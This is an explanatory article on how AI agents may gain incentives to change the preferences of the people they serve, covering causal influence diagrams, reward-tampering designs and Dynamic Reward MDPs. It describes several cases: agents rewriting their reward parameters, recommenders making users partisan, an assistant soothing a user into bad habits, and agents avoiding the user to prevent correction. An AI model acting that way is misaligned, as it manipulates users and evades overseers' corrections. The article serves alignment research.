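# Human preferences as variables that an AI agent can change

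## Reward functions, causal diagrams and the assumption of fixed preferences

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts for people needs some representation of what they want. Most formal work uses a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and assumes that the rule stays the same while the system learns it and acts on it. But people's tastes, opinions and aims change, and a system that recommends videos, answers questions or manages someone's diary may cause some of that change. Other work therefore treats a person's preferences as a series of variables, one for each moment, which the system's actions can alter. This raises a technical question about what such a system has an incentive to do to the people it serves, and a question of value about which of a person's successive preferences it should serve.

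The older models, in which preferences hold still, supply the vocabulary and most of the tools for both questions.

### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the system, or agent, is in some state, which describes whatever matters about the world at that moment, and it takes an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. A reward function gives a number for the step. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

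E_π [R_1 + R_2 + … + R_H]

Here R_t is the reward at step t, and H, the horizon, is the number of steps over which the rewards add up.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose the goal area starts empty and the nearest diamond takes four steps to deliver. With a horizon of ten, an agent that delivers the diamond at step 4 and leaves it there earns 1 on every step from 4 to 10, or 7 in all. With a horizon of three, it can't deliver a diamond in time, so it gains nothing by setting out.

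The model assumes that time passes in discrete steps, that the agent can choose its actions freely, that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the transition probabilities stay constant. Everitt and colleagues regard these as reasonable approximations, but they question the assumption that a designer can assign rewards so that maximizing reward means doing the intended task.

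In an MDP, a person's health, location or mood can be part of the state, which the agent's actions can change. The reward function represents what the person wants, and no action can change it. If the agent is uncertain about that function, modellers add a hidden parameter with a probability distribution over its possible values. The agent revises its estimate of the parameter as evidence comes in, but the parameter itself stays fixed.

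### What a causal influence diagram asserts

Causal influence diagrams show more clearly than the equations of an MDP which quantities an agent can affect, and which of those affect its reward. They combine the influence diagrams of decision analysis with the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable is a node, arrows connect the nodes, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point.

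A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the agent's choices. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, are all other variables. An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, usually drawn as a dotted line, and shows what the agent can observe when it chooses.

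*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. Fitness depends on the recommendation and on the user's physical activity, which the program cannot observe. Activity also affects the step count on a fitness tracker, and an information link runs from the step count to the recommendation.

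The graph gives only the structure, and a separate set of probability distributions specifies how each node depends on the nodes with arrows into it. An arrow from X to Y means that Y may depend directly on X, though a particular distribution can ignore X. Omitting the arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out a direct effect under every distribution. If no chain of arrows leads from X to Y, an outside intervention on X does not affect Y.

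Many of a diagram's assumptions are therefore in the arrows it omits. In the calorie example, no chain of arrows runs from the recommendation to physical activity, so the diagram rules out the possibility that the advice leads the user to exercise more. A modeller who doubts this cannot simply add an arrow, because activity already affects the recommendation through the step count and the new arrow would create a loop. The modeller can instead split activity into one node for today and another for tomorrow. Diagrams of MDPs split the state in the same way, into S_1, S_2, S_3 and so on.

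### The path test for control incentives

A causal diagram can help identify which variables an agent would benefit from influencing. An incentive in this sense is a property of the objective and the environment, and does not imply anything about the agent's internal workings.

Early work studied which variables an agent would benefit from setting at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that these include variables the agent cannot affect. By this standard, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. They also required that the agent's decision can affect the variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave the resulting concept its present name, the instrumental control incentive.

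The definition relies on a hypothetical comparison. Take a decision D, a variable X and the total utility U. Let X_d be the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. Let U(X_d) be the utility that would follow if X took that value while everything else responded to the agent's actual choice. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some situation and some alternative choice d exist for which

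E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

with both expectations conditional on what the agent observes in that situation. A plainer version appears in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, *Incentives from a causal perspective*. Imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts through every other route. If the copy confined to X makes a difference to utility, the incentive is present.

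Applying this definition requires the full set of probabilities, but checking whether an incentive is possible requires only the graph. In a diagram with one decision D, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. If no path leads from D to X, then X_d is X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. For the converse, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) constructs a case with the incentive for any diagram that contains such a path. Every node along the path copies the value of the one before it, and every other variable is zero. The agent then gets a utility of 1 by choosing 1, and would get 0 if the value passing through X were 0.

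*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's later opinions. Because those opinions lie on a path from decision to utility, the system can have an incentive under the test to shift them, for instance by showing emotive posts that make the user's clicking easier to predict. The user's original opinions also influence clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts to them, so the test rules out any incentive to control them.

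A diagram can therefore establish "the absence of instrumental goals, and never their presence", as Everitt and colleagues write. A path shows that the incentive to influence a variable exists under some set of probabilities consistent with the graph, but the actual probabilities may be different. If this user clicks on the same posts whatever their opinions, the path is still in the diagram but there is no incentive.

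A finding that a system has no incentive to change a user's opinions depends on the causal diagram's arrows being correct. Even then, the system may change those opinions as a by-product of its best policy, although the change contributes nothing to its utility. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

The theorem covers a single decision, but many agents act repeatedly. One workaround treats the whole policy as one decision, which does not show which step an incentive belongs to. Another examines one decision and holds the rest fixed, although later choices may adapt to it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework step by step to compare two ways of training. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can have a control incentive over the states and rewards at every step from the present one to the end. As elsewhere, a path in the diagram does not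 guarantee the incentive, since an agent whose reward never varies has nothing to gain from control. The alternative trains the agent on the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will prove later. That agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards, though it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

### The reward-tampering model and its fixed parameter

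*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering among the safety problems to which researchers have applied these diagrams. An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. The main treatment is the paper that introduced the rocks and diamonds example, which Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna first released in 2019 and revised in 2021. Its purpose is to find agent designs that have no incentive to tamper.

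The model separates the reward function that the user intends from the one that the machine computes. A fixed preference parameter, θ*, represents the intended reward function, and M_t is the implemented reward function, which the machine uses at time t. In state S_t, the agent receives the reward that M_t assigns, whereas the intended reward is the one that θ* would assign. D_t is the user's feedback. The original symbols correspond to the ones used here as follows.

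| Symbol in Everitt and colleagues | Symbol here | Meaning | What has an arrow into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Θᴿ* | θ* | Intended reward function | Nothing |
| Θᴿ_t | M_t | Implemented reward function at time t | θ*, and the previous M, state and action |
| D_t | D_t | Data from the user at time t | θ*, and the previous state and action |

The arrows into M_t represent both corrections by the user and interference by the agent. A modified version of the grid shows how the two interact, with one tile for the user and two tiles that hold the reward parameters for rocks and diamonds. Stepping on a parameter tile flips its value between −1 and +1. Stepping on the user's tile sets both parameters to what the user intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, M_1 wrongly rewards rocks. The user hopes that the agent will step on the user's tile to receive the correction and then gather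 diamonds. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both parameters to +1 and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it observes a reward of 3 at each step, while the intended reward is −1.

In the diagram, the path from the action A_1 through M_2 to the reward R_2 is the warning sign. The designers would prefer the agent to earn its reward through the state S_2.

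The model includes feedback because an implemented reward function is often learned from the user's ratings, demonstrations or instructions. In one version, M_t is removed from the diagram and reward depends directly on θ*, which the agent cannot observe and has to infer from D_t. The agent's actions can affect D_t, so it may influence the evidence it receives about θ*, but not θ* itself. Everitt and colleagues write that such agents are unable to tamper with θ* "by definition", because no arrow in the table enters θ*.

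The paper presents the fixed task as a simplification. Its conclusion lists a focus on learning "a fixed, intended task" among its assumptions, and its introduction says that it keeps to a single task "for simplicity", while agreeing with the philosopher Iason Gabriel that generally capable systems should ultimately answer to moral principles. The simplification matters little for the problem of an agent that rewrites its own scoring rule, but it matters more once the agent acts on the user. The paper cites a hypothesis of the computer scientist Stuart Russell that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state in order to generate more "likes". If the intended task is to serve useful content, the paper counts this as tampering, because the altered likes are misleading evidence about a task that has not changed. If the user's idea of useful content had changed, the model would have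 no variable to represent that change.

### Alice's two requests

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap with a person named Alice. For health reasons, she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

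A fixed θ* can accommodate a good deal of variation. It can contain a rule such as "salad on weekdays, pizza on Fridays", and it can let the value of a meal depend on how tired Alice is, provided that she holds to the same rule throughout. Her two requests are harder to fit. At the outset, Alice prefers that the assistant refuse her later order, but at the later date she prefers that it comply with that same order. No single ranking of refusal and compliance contains both preferences, so an assistant that assumes a fixed θ* cannot represent that she meant both. It has to read the two messages as evidence about the same underlying quantity and treat at least one of them as a mistake, a lapse or noise. It might guess that her real preference is the one she had when she made the plan, or the one she has now that she is hungry.

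Suppose further that the assistant was rewarded in training for Alice's future satisfaction, and learned that soothing her worries about health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and Alice ends up eating badly, feeling no guilt and being truly satisfied. The earlier Alice might have found this outcome horrifying and the influence manipulative. In a diagram that represents her preferences by θ*, the path test would show no incentive to change them, because no arrow from the assistant's actions could reach θ*. Carroll and colleagues respond to such cases with the Dynamic Reward MDP, a decision model in which the reward function itself can change.

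## Preferences drawn as a chain of variables

To represent Alice's change of mind, a modeller can replace the single parameter θ* with a series of preference states, θ_1, θ_2, θ_3, .... Each θ_t stands for whatever in a person at time t determines how they rate outcomes. Most of the model's content is in its arrows, each of which represents a separate claim about people that could be wrong.

### The arrows, one at a time

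An arrow from θ_t to θ_{t+1} represents persistence, because what someone wants today affects what they will want tomorrow. The older model, with its fixed θ*, is the special case in which θ_{t+1} always equals θ_t. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that this case describes preferences over a whole life poorly. Adolescents give extra weight to novelty and social approval, while older people increasingly favour close relationships and emotional stability.

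Surroundings also affect preferences, so the diagram needs an arrow from the world state S_t to θ_{t+1}. Hunger and scarcity, for example, make people more inclined towards immediate relief. This is only weak evidence for the chain, because a fixed rule can include a clause about hunger, just as it could allow for Alice's tiredness. Changes that follow from people's own choices are harder to fit into a fixed rule. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mainly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. An agent that learns by asking people to choose may therefore change the preferences it is trying to measure, so the diagram also needs an arrow from the feedback D_t to θ_{t+1}.

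The arrow from the agent's action A_t to θ_{t+1} represents direct influence, through what the system shows or says. It means the agent may be able to steer preferences, whereas if they changed only with age, the agent would need to predict them but couldn't affect them. Even without this arrow, the action can influence preferences indirectly, through the world. For example, a program that manages someone's diary may change their tastes by changing whom they spend time with. Kanwal and Tran regard influence by AI systems as unavoidable, although much of the evidence they review concerns older media, social networks and the framing of questions.

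The arrow from θ_t to D_t means that feedback at time t is evidence about the person's preferences at time t. Alice's two requests then no longer conflict, because D_1 is evidence about θ_1 and D_2 is evidence about θ_2. The agent can still learn something about θ_1 from D_2, but only if it knows how θ_1 turned into θ_2.

Feedback also keeps its arrows from the previous state and action, because the wording of a question can change the answer. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about survival than when they read about mortality, though the probabilities were the same. A modeller could assume that the wording changed only people's answers, or that it changed their preferences too. Kanwal and Tran take the second view, writing that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation".

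An arrow from a preference state to the reward represents the designer's choice of objective. The reward R_3 could depend on θ_3, the person's preferences at the time, or on θ_1, their initial preferences. If each reward depends on the person's current preferences, the diagram contains the path A_1 → θ_2 → R_2, and the agent may gain by making the person easier to please. If every reward depends on θ_1, that path is gone, and the agent can't influence θ_1 because no action comes before it.

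Finally, people act on their preferences when they buy things, vote or move house, so an arrow runs from θ_t to S_{t+1}. This creates a longer path, A_1 → θ_2 → S_3 → R_3, which exists even if θ_1 determines every reward. The complete diagram has the following structure.

| Variable | What has an arrow into it |
|---|---|
| World state S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t and θ_t |
| Preference state θ_{t+1} | θ_t, S_t, A_t and D_t |
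| Feedback D_{t+1} | θ_{t+1}, S_t and A_t |
| Reward R_{t+1} | S_{t+1} and whichever preference state the designer selects |
| Action A_t | Information links from S_t and from all feedback so far |

### Posts, opinions and clicks

The recommender system in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) is a two-step version of this chain. In its diagram, the user's original opinions correspond to θ_1 and the influenced opinions to θ_2. The original opinions affect both the influenced opinions and the system's model of the user, which the system observes when it chooses posts.

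Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system chooses between a long run of political posts and a long run of apolitical ones. With their original opinions, the user would click on 30% of political posts and 40% of apolitical ones. But political posts soon make the user more partisan, and a partisan user clicks on 70% of them. The best policy is therefore to show political posts, which get about 70 clicks per hundred. The test for a control incentive is whether utility would change if the user saw the same political posts but had the opinions they would have had after apolitical ones. Clicks would fall from about 70 to 30 per hundred, so the changed opinions contribute to the system's utility and the incentive is present.

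Everitt and colleagues propose fixing the system by changing its reward. It would be rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the example, political posts would then score 30 per hundred and apolitical posts 40, so the system would choose apolitical posts. The influenced opinions no longer have an arrow into the utility, so by the path test the system has no incentive to control them. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it continues to offer content that suits the user.

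The repair depends on how the designers train the click model. Everitt and colleagues specify that it must predict the original user's clicks, excluding any effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would receive if the system offered that post individually.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that companies commonly fit such models to records of past users' behaviour. In the example, those records would show that people who began with the same opinions and then saw a run of political posts clicked on 70% of them. A model fitted to the records would predict 70 clicks per hundred posts, so the system would go back to showing political posts. The causal influence diagram is the same whichever way the designers train the model.

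To show the difference, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer of variables, called mechanisms, which specify how each ordinary variable depends on the variables with arrows into it. If the click model comes from past records, an arrow runs from the mechanism for influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another runs from there to the system's policy. Suppose political posts stopped making people partisan. New records would show 30 clicks per hundred, and after retraining the system would switch to apolitical posts. Its policy adapts to how people respond to influence, and Kenton and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way. It is the whole process of collecting data and retraining that adapts, since a policy with frozen parameters would not change.

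They conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no arrows point to any mechanism except a decision's. They consider this a reasonable assumption in many settings. Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers, so the second partly corrects the first.

The original diagram has no arrow from the user's opinions to how much they use the service, so it cannot represent a problem that remains even with a properly trained click model. Suppose partisan users look at 200 posts a week and other users look at 100. Political posts then earn 60 predicted clicks a week (30 per hundred posts), while apolitical posts earn 40. The system again gains by changing the user's opinions, even though it values every post according to their original opinions.

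### Three designs and their assumptions

The rocks-and-diamonds paper examines three designs meant to remove the incentive to tamper with the implemented reward function M_t. Everitt and colleagues derive their guarantees by assuming that M_t is private (it cannot directly affect the world), that reward functions are uninformative (they carry no information about how the world will change), and that rewards are state-based (the reward at each step depends on the state of the world, not on what the reward function has become by then). Similar conditions apply to the user's feedback when an agent learns θ* directly.

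Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not fully hold in many contexts. For example, a machine might alter its own reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Their results also concern a fixed θ*. The consequences described below for a changing θ are inferences from their assumptions, and no theorem in the paper covers them.

### Learning the intended reward directly

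Everitt and colleagues call an agent that infers θ* from feedback a direct-learning agent. Every path from feedback to reward passes through the agent's own later actions, so feedback is useful to the agent only as information. The agent's only possible incentive regarding the feedback is therefore to make it more informative about θ*. In the grid world, if the agent knows that the user's correction is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It would ignore a source it knew to be untrustworthy.

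The guarantee does not exclude unpleasant ways of gathering information, such as forcibly interrogating the user. The agent also never observes θ*, so the designer has to specify how feedback depends on it. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should accept.

Once preferences change, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn. If the target is the current θ_t, the agent can now tamper with its target, because its actions can affect θ_2. Learning more accurately does not prevent this, because an assistant that knows exactly how soothing Alice would change her preferences is better able to change them.

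If the target is θ_1, no action can alter it, so that part of the guarantee still holds. But later feedback comes from θ_2 and θ_3, and it reveals less about θ_1 the more the person has changed. The agent can keep the feedback informative by keeping the person the same. The incentive to keep feedback informative is mostly harmless when θ* is fixed, but here it could lead to lock-in, in which the agent holds someone in a preference state that they would otherwise have left. The designer also has to specify how preferences change over time, and the agent cannot check that specification by observing the preferences.

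It is also doubtful that feedback from people meets the condition of being private. If answering a question changes what someone wants, and they then act on the new preference, their answer affects the world directly, rather than through the agent's actions. The agent may then choose its questions partly for their effect on the person.

If the designer keeps θ* fixed in the model, the agent will not plan such changes, but it will misread any that it causes by accident. For example, if its recommendations made someone partisan, it would tend to conclude that the person had always been partisan.

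### The reward under a safe policy

Another design uses a fixed policy, π^safe, that is not optimised for reward. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed π^safe, then maximises that function in the actual world. In the grid world, an agent following π^safe would go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected its reward function to favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

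Under the three assumptions, the agent's only possible incentive to influence its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. The designer does not need to specify how feedback depends on θ*. The agent can learn to predict the hypothetical reward function from experience if the process that produces it is stable and works the same way under both policies. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under π^safe.

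This design can be extended to changing preferences if the target is the preferences that the person would have had at each time under π^safe. The agent's actual behaviour cannot alter that target, so this protection still holds. The agent can also adapt to changes that would have happened anyway, such as a teenager losing interest in a game.

A safe policy is much harder to define. A robot that stands still in a grid world leaves the user's preferences alone, but a silent companion program or a feed in date order may still affect the person who uses it. The choice of π^safe therefore helps to determine which preferences the agent serves. The actual person's preferences may also diverge from those of the hypothetical person. Someone who takes up the cello at the agent's suggestion could find that the agent continues to plan for a person who never played. Because preferences can change in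 this model, disregarding such an update means disregarding something the person really wants, whereas with a fixed θ* it might mean disregarding bad evidence.

### Optimising the current reward

The remaining design, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, evaluates the future with the reward function that the agent has now. At time k, the agent maximises

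R(S_{k+1}; M_k) + R(S_{k+2}; M_k) + … + R(S_m; M_k)

where m is the final time step. If M changes, the agent may undo its own work, for instance by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, or TI, and distinguish two ways of handling it.

A TI-considering agent takes into account that its later actions will follow its later reward function. It therefore has an incentive to keep that function as it is, and under the three assumptions it can have no other incentive regarding the function. In the grid world, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions. If the reward function is private and state-based, this agent has no incentive to influence it. In the grid world, it gathers diamonds as intended and doesn't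 avoid the user or touch the parameter tiles.

Suppose that M_k is always an accurate copy of the person's current preferences θ_k. The TI-considering agent can then keep its later objective the same by preventing the person's preferences from changing, so it resists the person's own development as well as correction. This weakens the TI-ignoring agent's guarantee less than those of the other two designs, because that agent does not have the same reason to interfere. When Alice changes her mind, it follows her new preferences and would have gained nothing by preventing the change in its objective.

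But the agent ignores only changes in its own future objective. It still has to predict what Alice will do, and her actions will follow her future preferences. If the agent assumed she would always act on θ_1, it would be wrong about what she will eat.

### Why privacy fails for people

The privacy assumption is plausible for a reward function in a computer file, which may have little effect on the world except through the machine's own actions. It fails for human preferences because people act on them. In all three designs, the agent's action A_1 can affect the person's later preferences θ_2, which affect the state S_3 and so the reward R_3. This path exists whichever preferences determine the reward, so an agent that serves the earlier preferences θ_1 can still have an incentive to change θ_2.

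Carroll and colleagues give an example that they admit is implausible but isolates the effect. Charlie aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. His AI system can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Under his original preferences, the reward is 0 for this outcome and −1 if the system leaves him alone. A system that serves his original preferences therefore gets more reward by changing them. Under his new preferences, the same outcome has a reward of −5, because he is anxious and still falls short of his target.

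The incentive can also work in the opposite direction. Carroll and colleagues describe a variant of a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. In addition to the shared score, the person gets a bonus of θ for each onion delivered and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a task makes the person like it more. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate halves it.

The person starts at θ = 0, with no interest in onions for their own sake. They wander across the kitchen and notice that they could help the score by dropping an onion into a pot on the way back. Doing so would raise θ to 1/2, and they would then spend more time on onions and less on plates. The original preferences give no bonus for onions, so a robot that serves those preferences has a reason to block the person from delivering the first one.

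This scenario is a thought experiment, and its incentive is weak. A finished soup is worth 25 points, while a plate adds a bonus of at most 1. Blocking the onion gains points only if it barely reduces the number of soups finished.

The state-based assumption is also doubtful for people, who often care about what they will come to want. Kanwal and Tran's account of people's preferences includes a layer about which motivations should govern their actions. If θ_1 includes such a preference, the reward depends on θ_2 directly, without any action by the person in between. The resulting incentive to change preferences may be welcome. For example, if a smoker wants to lose the craving for cigarettes, an assistant has a reason to help.

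A designer can remove the route through people's actions by rewarding only outcomes that those actions don't affect, such as the accuracy of a translation. This suits a narrow tool better than a general assistant. Alternatively, the agent can ignore any benefit it would gain through θ_2, which is the idea behind path-specific objectives.

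## Decision processes with changing reward functions

A causal diagram gives the structure of a decision problem, but a modeller also needs probabilities and ratings to work out which policy is best. The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues includes both.

A DR-MDP has five components:

- a set of world states, where S_t describes the person's surroundings at time t
- a set Θ of preference states, where θ_t is the one that the person is in at time t
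- a set of actions for the agent
- a transition function, T(S_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | S_t, θ_t, A_t), which gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next preference state
- a family of reward functions, one for each preference state, where R_θ(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1}) is the rating that the person would give, in preference state θ, to the step in which action A_t led from S_t to S_{t+1}

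A single transition function covers both the world and the person, because one action can change both. A cookery course, for example, might change what Alice can cook and what she likes to eat. The function represents the same dependencies as the arrows into S_{t+1} and θ_{t+1} in the chain diagram. The model has no component for feedback because it assumes the reward functions are known.

Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would return if a designer applied it to the person while they were in state θ. The method would almost certainly return two different functions for the same person at times 80 years apart. Under this definition, what belongs in θ depends partly on which other factors, such as moods or mistaken beliefs, the method can separate from preferences.

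Each step in a DR-MDP has a rating for every preference state in Θ, including those the person is not in at the time, whereas a step in an ordinary MDP has only one reward. For example, Alice's fast-food order has a low rating under her earlier preferences and a high one under her present ones. The model includes her current state, but this does not make that state's rating the one that counts. People often have views about times when they will feel differently. For instance, someone may strongly object to a future in which an AI system manipulates them and they are happy about it.

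### Optimality and normative ambiguity

With several ratings for each step, there is no single total for the agent to maximise. Carroll and colleagues therefore define what is optimal relative to one preference state at a time. A policy π is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

E_π [R_θ(S_1, A_1, S_2) + R_θ(S_2, A_2, S_3) + … + R_θ(S_H, A_H, S_{H+1})]

The subscript θ is the same in every term, so every rating comes from the one chosen preference state, even though the person's actual preferences may change along the way and those changes may affect what happens.

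A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable preference state. A preference state is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring. An ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP with only one preference state, so it cannot be ambiguous.

A person can give different ratings in two preference states without creating ambiguity. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person has two states, which could be called stern and generous. The agent can do nothing, which makes the person stern at the next step, or influence them, which makes them generous. In the stern state, the person rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. In the generous state, the ratings are 25 and 20. In both states, the person prefers that the agent do nothing, so always doing nothing is optimal under both sets of ratings.

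The definition uses each reward function only to rank policies. Multiplying all the generous ratings by a thousand would not change the ranking, so a modeller can test for ambiguity without deciding whether a rating of 5 means the same thing in both states. However, the test has only two outcomes and doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is. A DR-MDP can be ambiguous because of a preference state that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring under a policy nobody would adopt.

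### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate normative ambiguity with a man named Bob, whose preferences can be in one of two states, natural or influenced. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state at the next step, or do nothing, which puts him in the natural state. The world state never changes. The ratings are as follows.

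| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's rating | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's rating | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies at every step, whatever state Bob is in. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even after he comes to believe them. Influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even after he stops believing them.

With a horizon of three steps, the totals depend only on how many times the system shows the content.

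| Times shown | Total by natural Bob's ratings | Total by influenced Bob's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 |

Over any horizon, each additional showing lowers natural Bob's total by 110 and raises influenced Bob's by 200. Never showing the content is thus the only optimal policy by natural Bob's ratings and the worst possible policy by influenced Bob's, and the reverse is true of always showing it. Choosing at random would not help, since it would only average the rows of the table. The DR-MDP is therefore normatively ambiguous.

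Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on the numbers. If influenced Bob rated both actions at −100, he would be indifferent between them, and doing nothing would be optimal for both versions of Bob. They didn't measure the ratings in the example, but argue that a reward-learning method could plausibly produce similar ones. A man who despises conspiracy theorists might report that he would hate to be shown conspiracy content, perhaps most of all if he had become a conspiracy theorist himself. The example shows that normative ambiguity is possible, but not how common it is among real users.

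### Making preferences part of the state

One could object that none of this requires a new model. The state of an ordinary MDP can already include a person's health or mood, so it could include their preferences too. The state would then be the pair (S_t, θ_t), and a single reward function could assign different values to the same event depending on θ_t. An MDP whose state has separate components like this is called a factored MDP.

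Carroll and colleagues reply that the proposal has two possible readings. In one, the reward function uses the rating the person would give at the time, R_{θ_t}(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1}). This gives the agent a definite objective, but only because the modeller has selected one of the available ratings. The new state also includes the person's preferences at the end of the step, θ_{t+1}, and this reading leaves them out without justification.

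One consequence of the choice is that the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever the horizon is three steps or more. The stern and generous states give a starker example, because in both states the person would rather the agent didn't influence them. Suppose the person starts in the stern state and the horizon is three. If the agent always does nothing, the person's ratings at the time are 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 15. If it influences the person twice and then does nothing, the ratings are 0, 20 and 25, for a total of 45. The objective therefore leads the agent to override the person's preference and influence them.

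Carroll and colleagues consider whether this outcome could be defended on the grounds that the person is better off in a state where they rate everything higher, but think the agent should respect a judgement on which all of the person's reward functions agree. They also point out that adding up ratings from different times assumes a common scale. If the higher ratings only reflect a habit of giving high marks, the extra 30 points do not represent any benefit to the person.

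On the other reading, putting θ_t into the state leaves open which preferences the reward function should use, just as a DR-MDP does until the modeller chooses an objective. The modeller could use natural Bob's ratings throughout, including for the steps at which he is in the influenced state, or influenced Bob's ratings throughout. A factored MDP is also less convenient than a DR-MDP for comparing these options, because it records only one number per step. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories while he is in the influenced state, a DR-MDP includes both influenced Bob's 100 and natural Bob's −100, while a factored MDP includes only the one the modeller entered.

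The objection does succeed for people who always keep the same rule about which of their preferences should count. For example, someone may always want to be served according to their current wishes, and a single reward function that depends on θ_t can represent that rule. Bob has no such rule, because in each state he wants his present preferences to govern the times when he will have different ones.

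### Rewriting the model as an ordinary MDP

To get a definite policy from an ambiguous DR-MDP, a designer has to choose an objective. Carroll and colleagues represent the objective as a function U(ξ) that assigns a number to each run, where ξ is the record of every world state, preference state and action in the run. The agent maximises the expected value of U. For example, U could be the total of natural Bob's ratings or the total of influenced Bob's ratings.

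They prove that for any choice of U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP in which exactly the same policies are optimal. The proof constructs it as follows:

1. The state at time t becomes the whole history up to that time, including all past preference states and actions.
2. After each action, the transition function adds that action, the new world state and the new preference state to the history.
3. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the agent receives U(ξ) for the run as a whole.

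The total reward for any run is then U(ξ), so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. The state has to include the history because an objective may depend on anything that has happened. In Bob's case, a horizon of three gives seven histories at which the system has to act and eight complete runs, while a horizon of 20 gives more than a million runs. Many objectives need a much smaller state. For example, if the designer adds up the ratings the person gives at the time, the world state and the current preference state are enough.

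The theorem doesn't help the designer choose an objective, because the construction starts from one. If U(ξ) is the total of natural Bob's ratings over three steps, the resulting MDP gives a reward of 30 for never showing conspiracy theories and −300 for always showing them. If U(ξ) is the total of influenced Bob's ratings, the rewards are −300 and 300. Both are valid MDPs with a clear optimal policy, but the two policies are opposite. Even if there were one correct way to weigh all of a person's successive preferences, the theorem would guarantee only that some MDP represents it.

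A fixed reward function is therefore compatible with changing preferences, provided it represents an objective that someone has chosen for good reasons. A designer who writes down a single reward function, or trains a system on whatever ratings are available, can choose an objective without noticing. The theorem covers only objectives that score each run separately, so it may not cover a requirement about probabilities, such as that Bob should become a conspiracy theorist no more often than he would have without the system.

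Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer cannot find the right objective in the structure of the DR-MDP alone. They give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she rates doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she rates doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants to be nudged even at times when she will be tired and won't want it.

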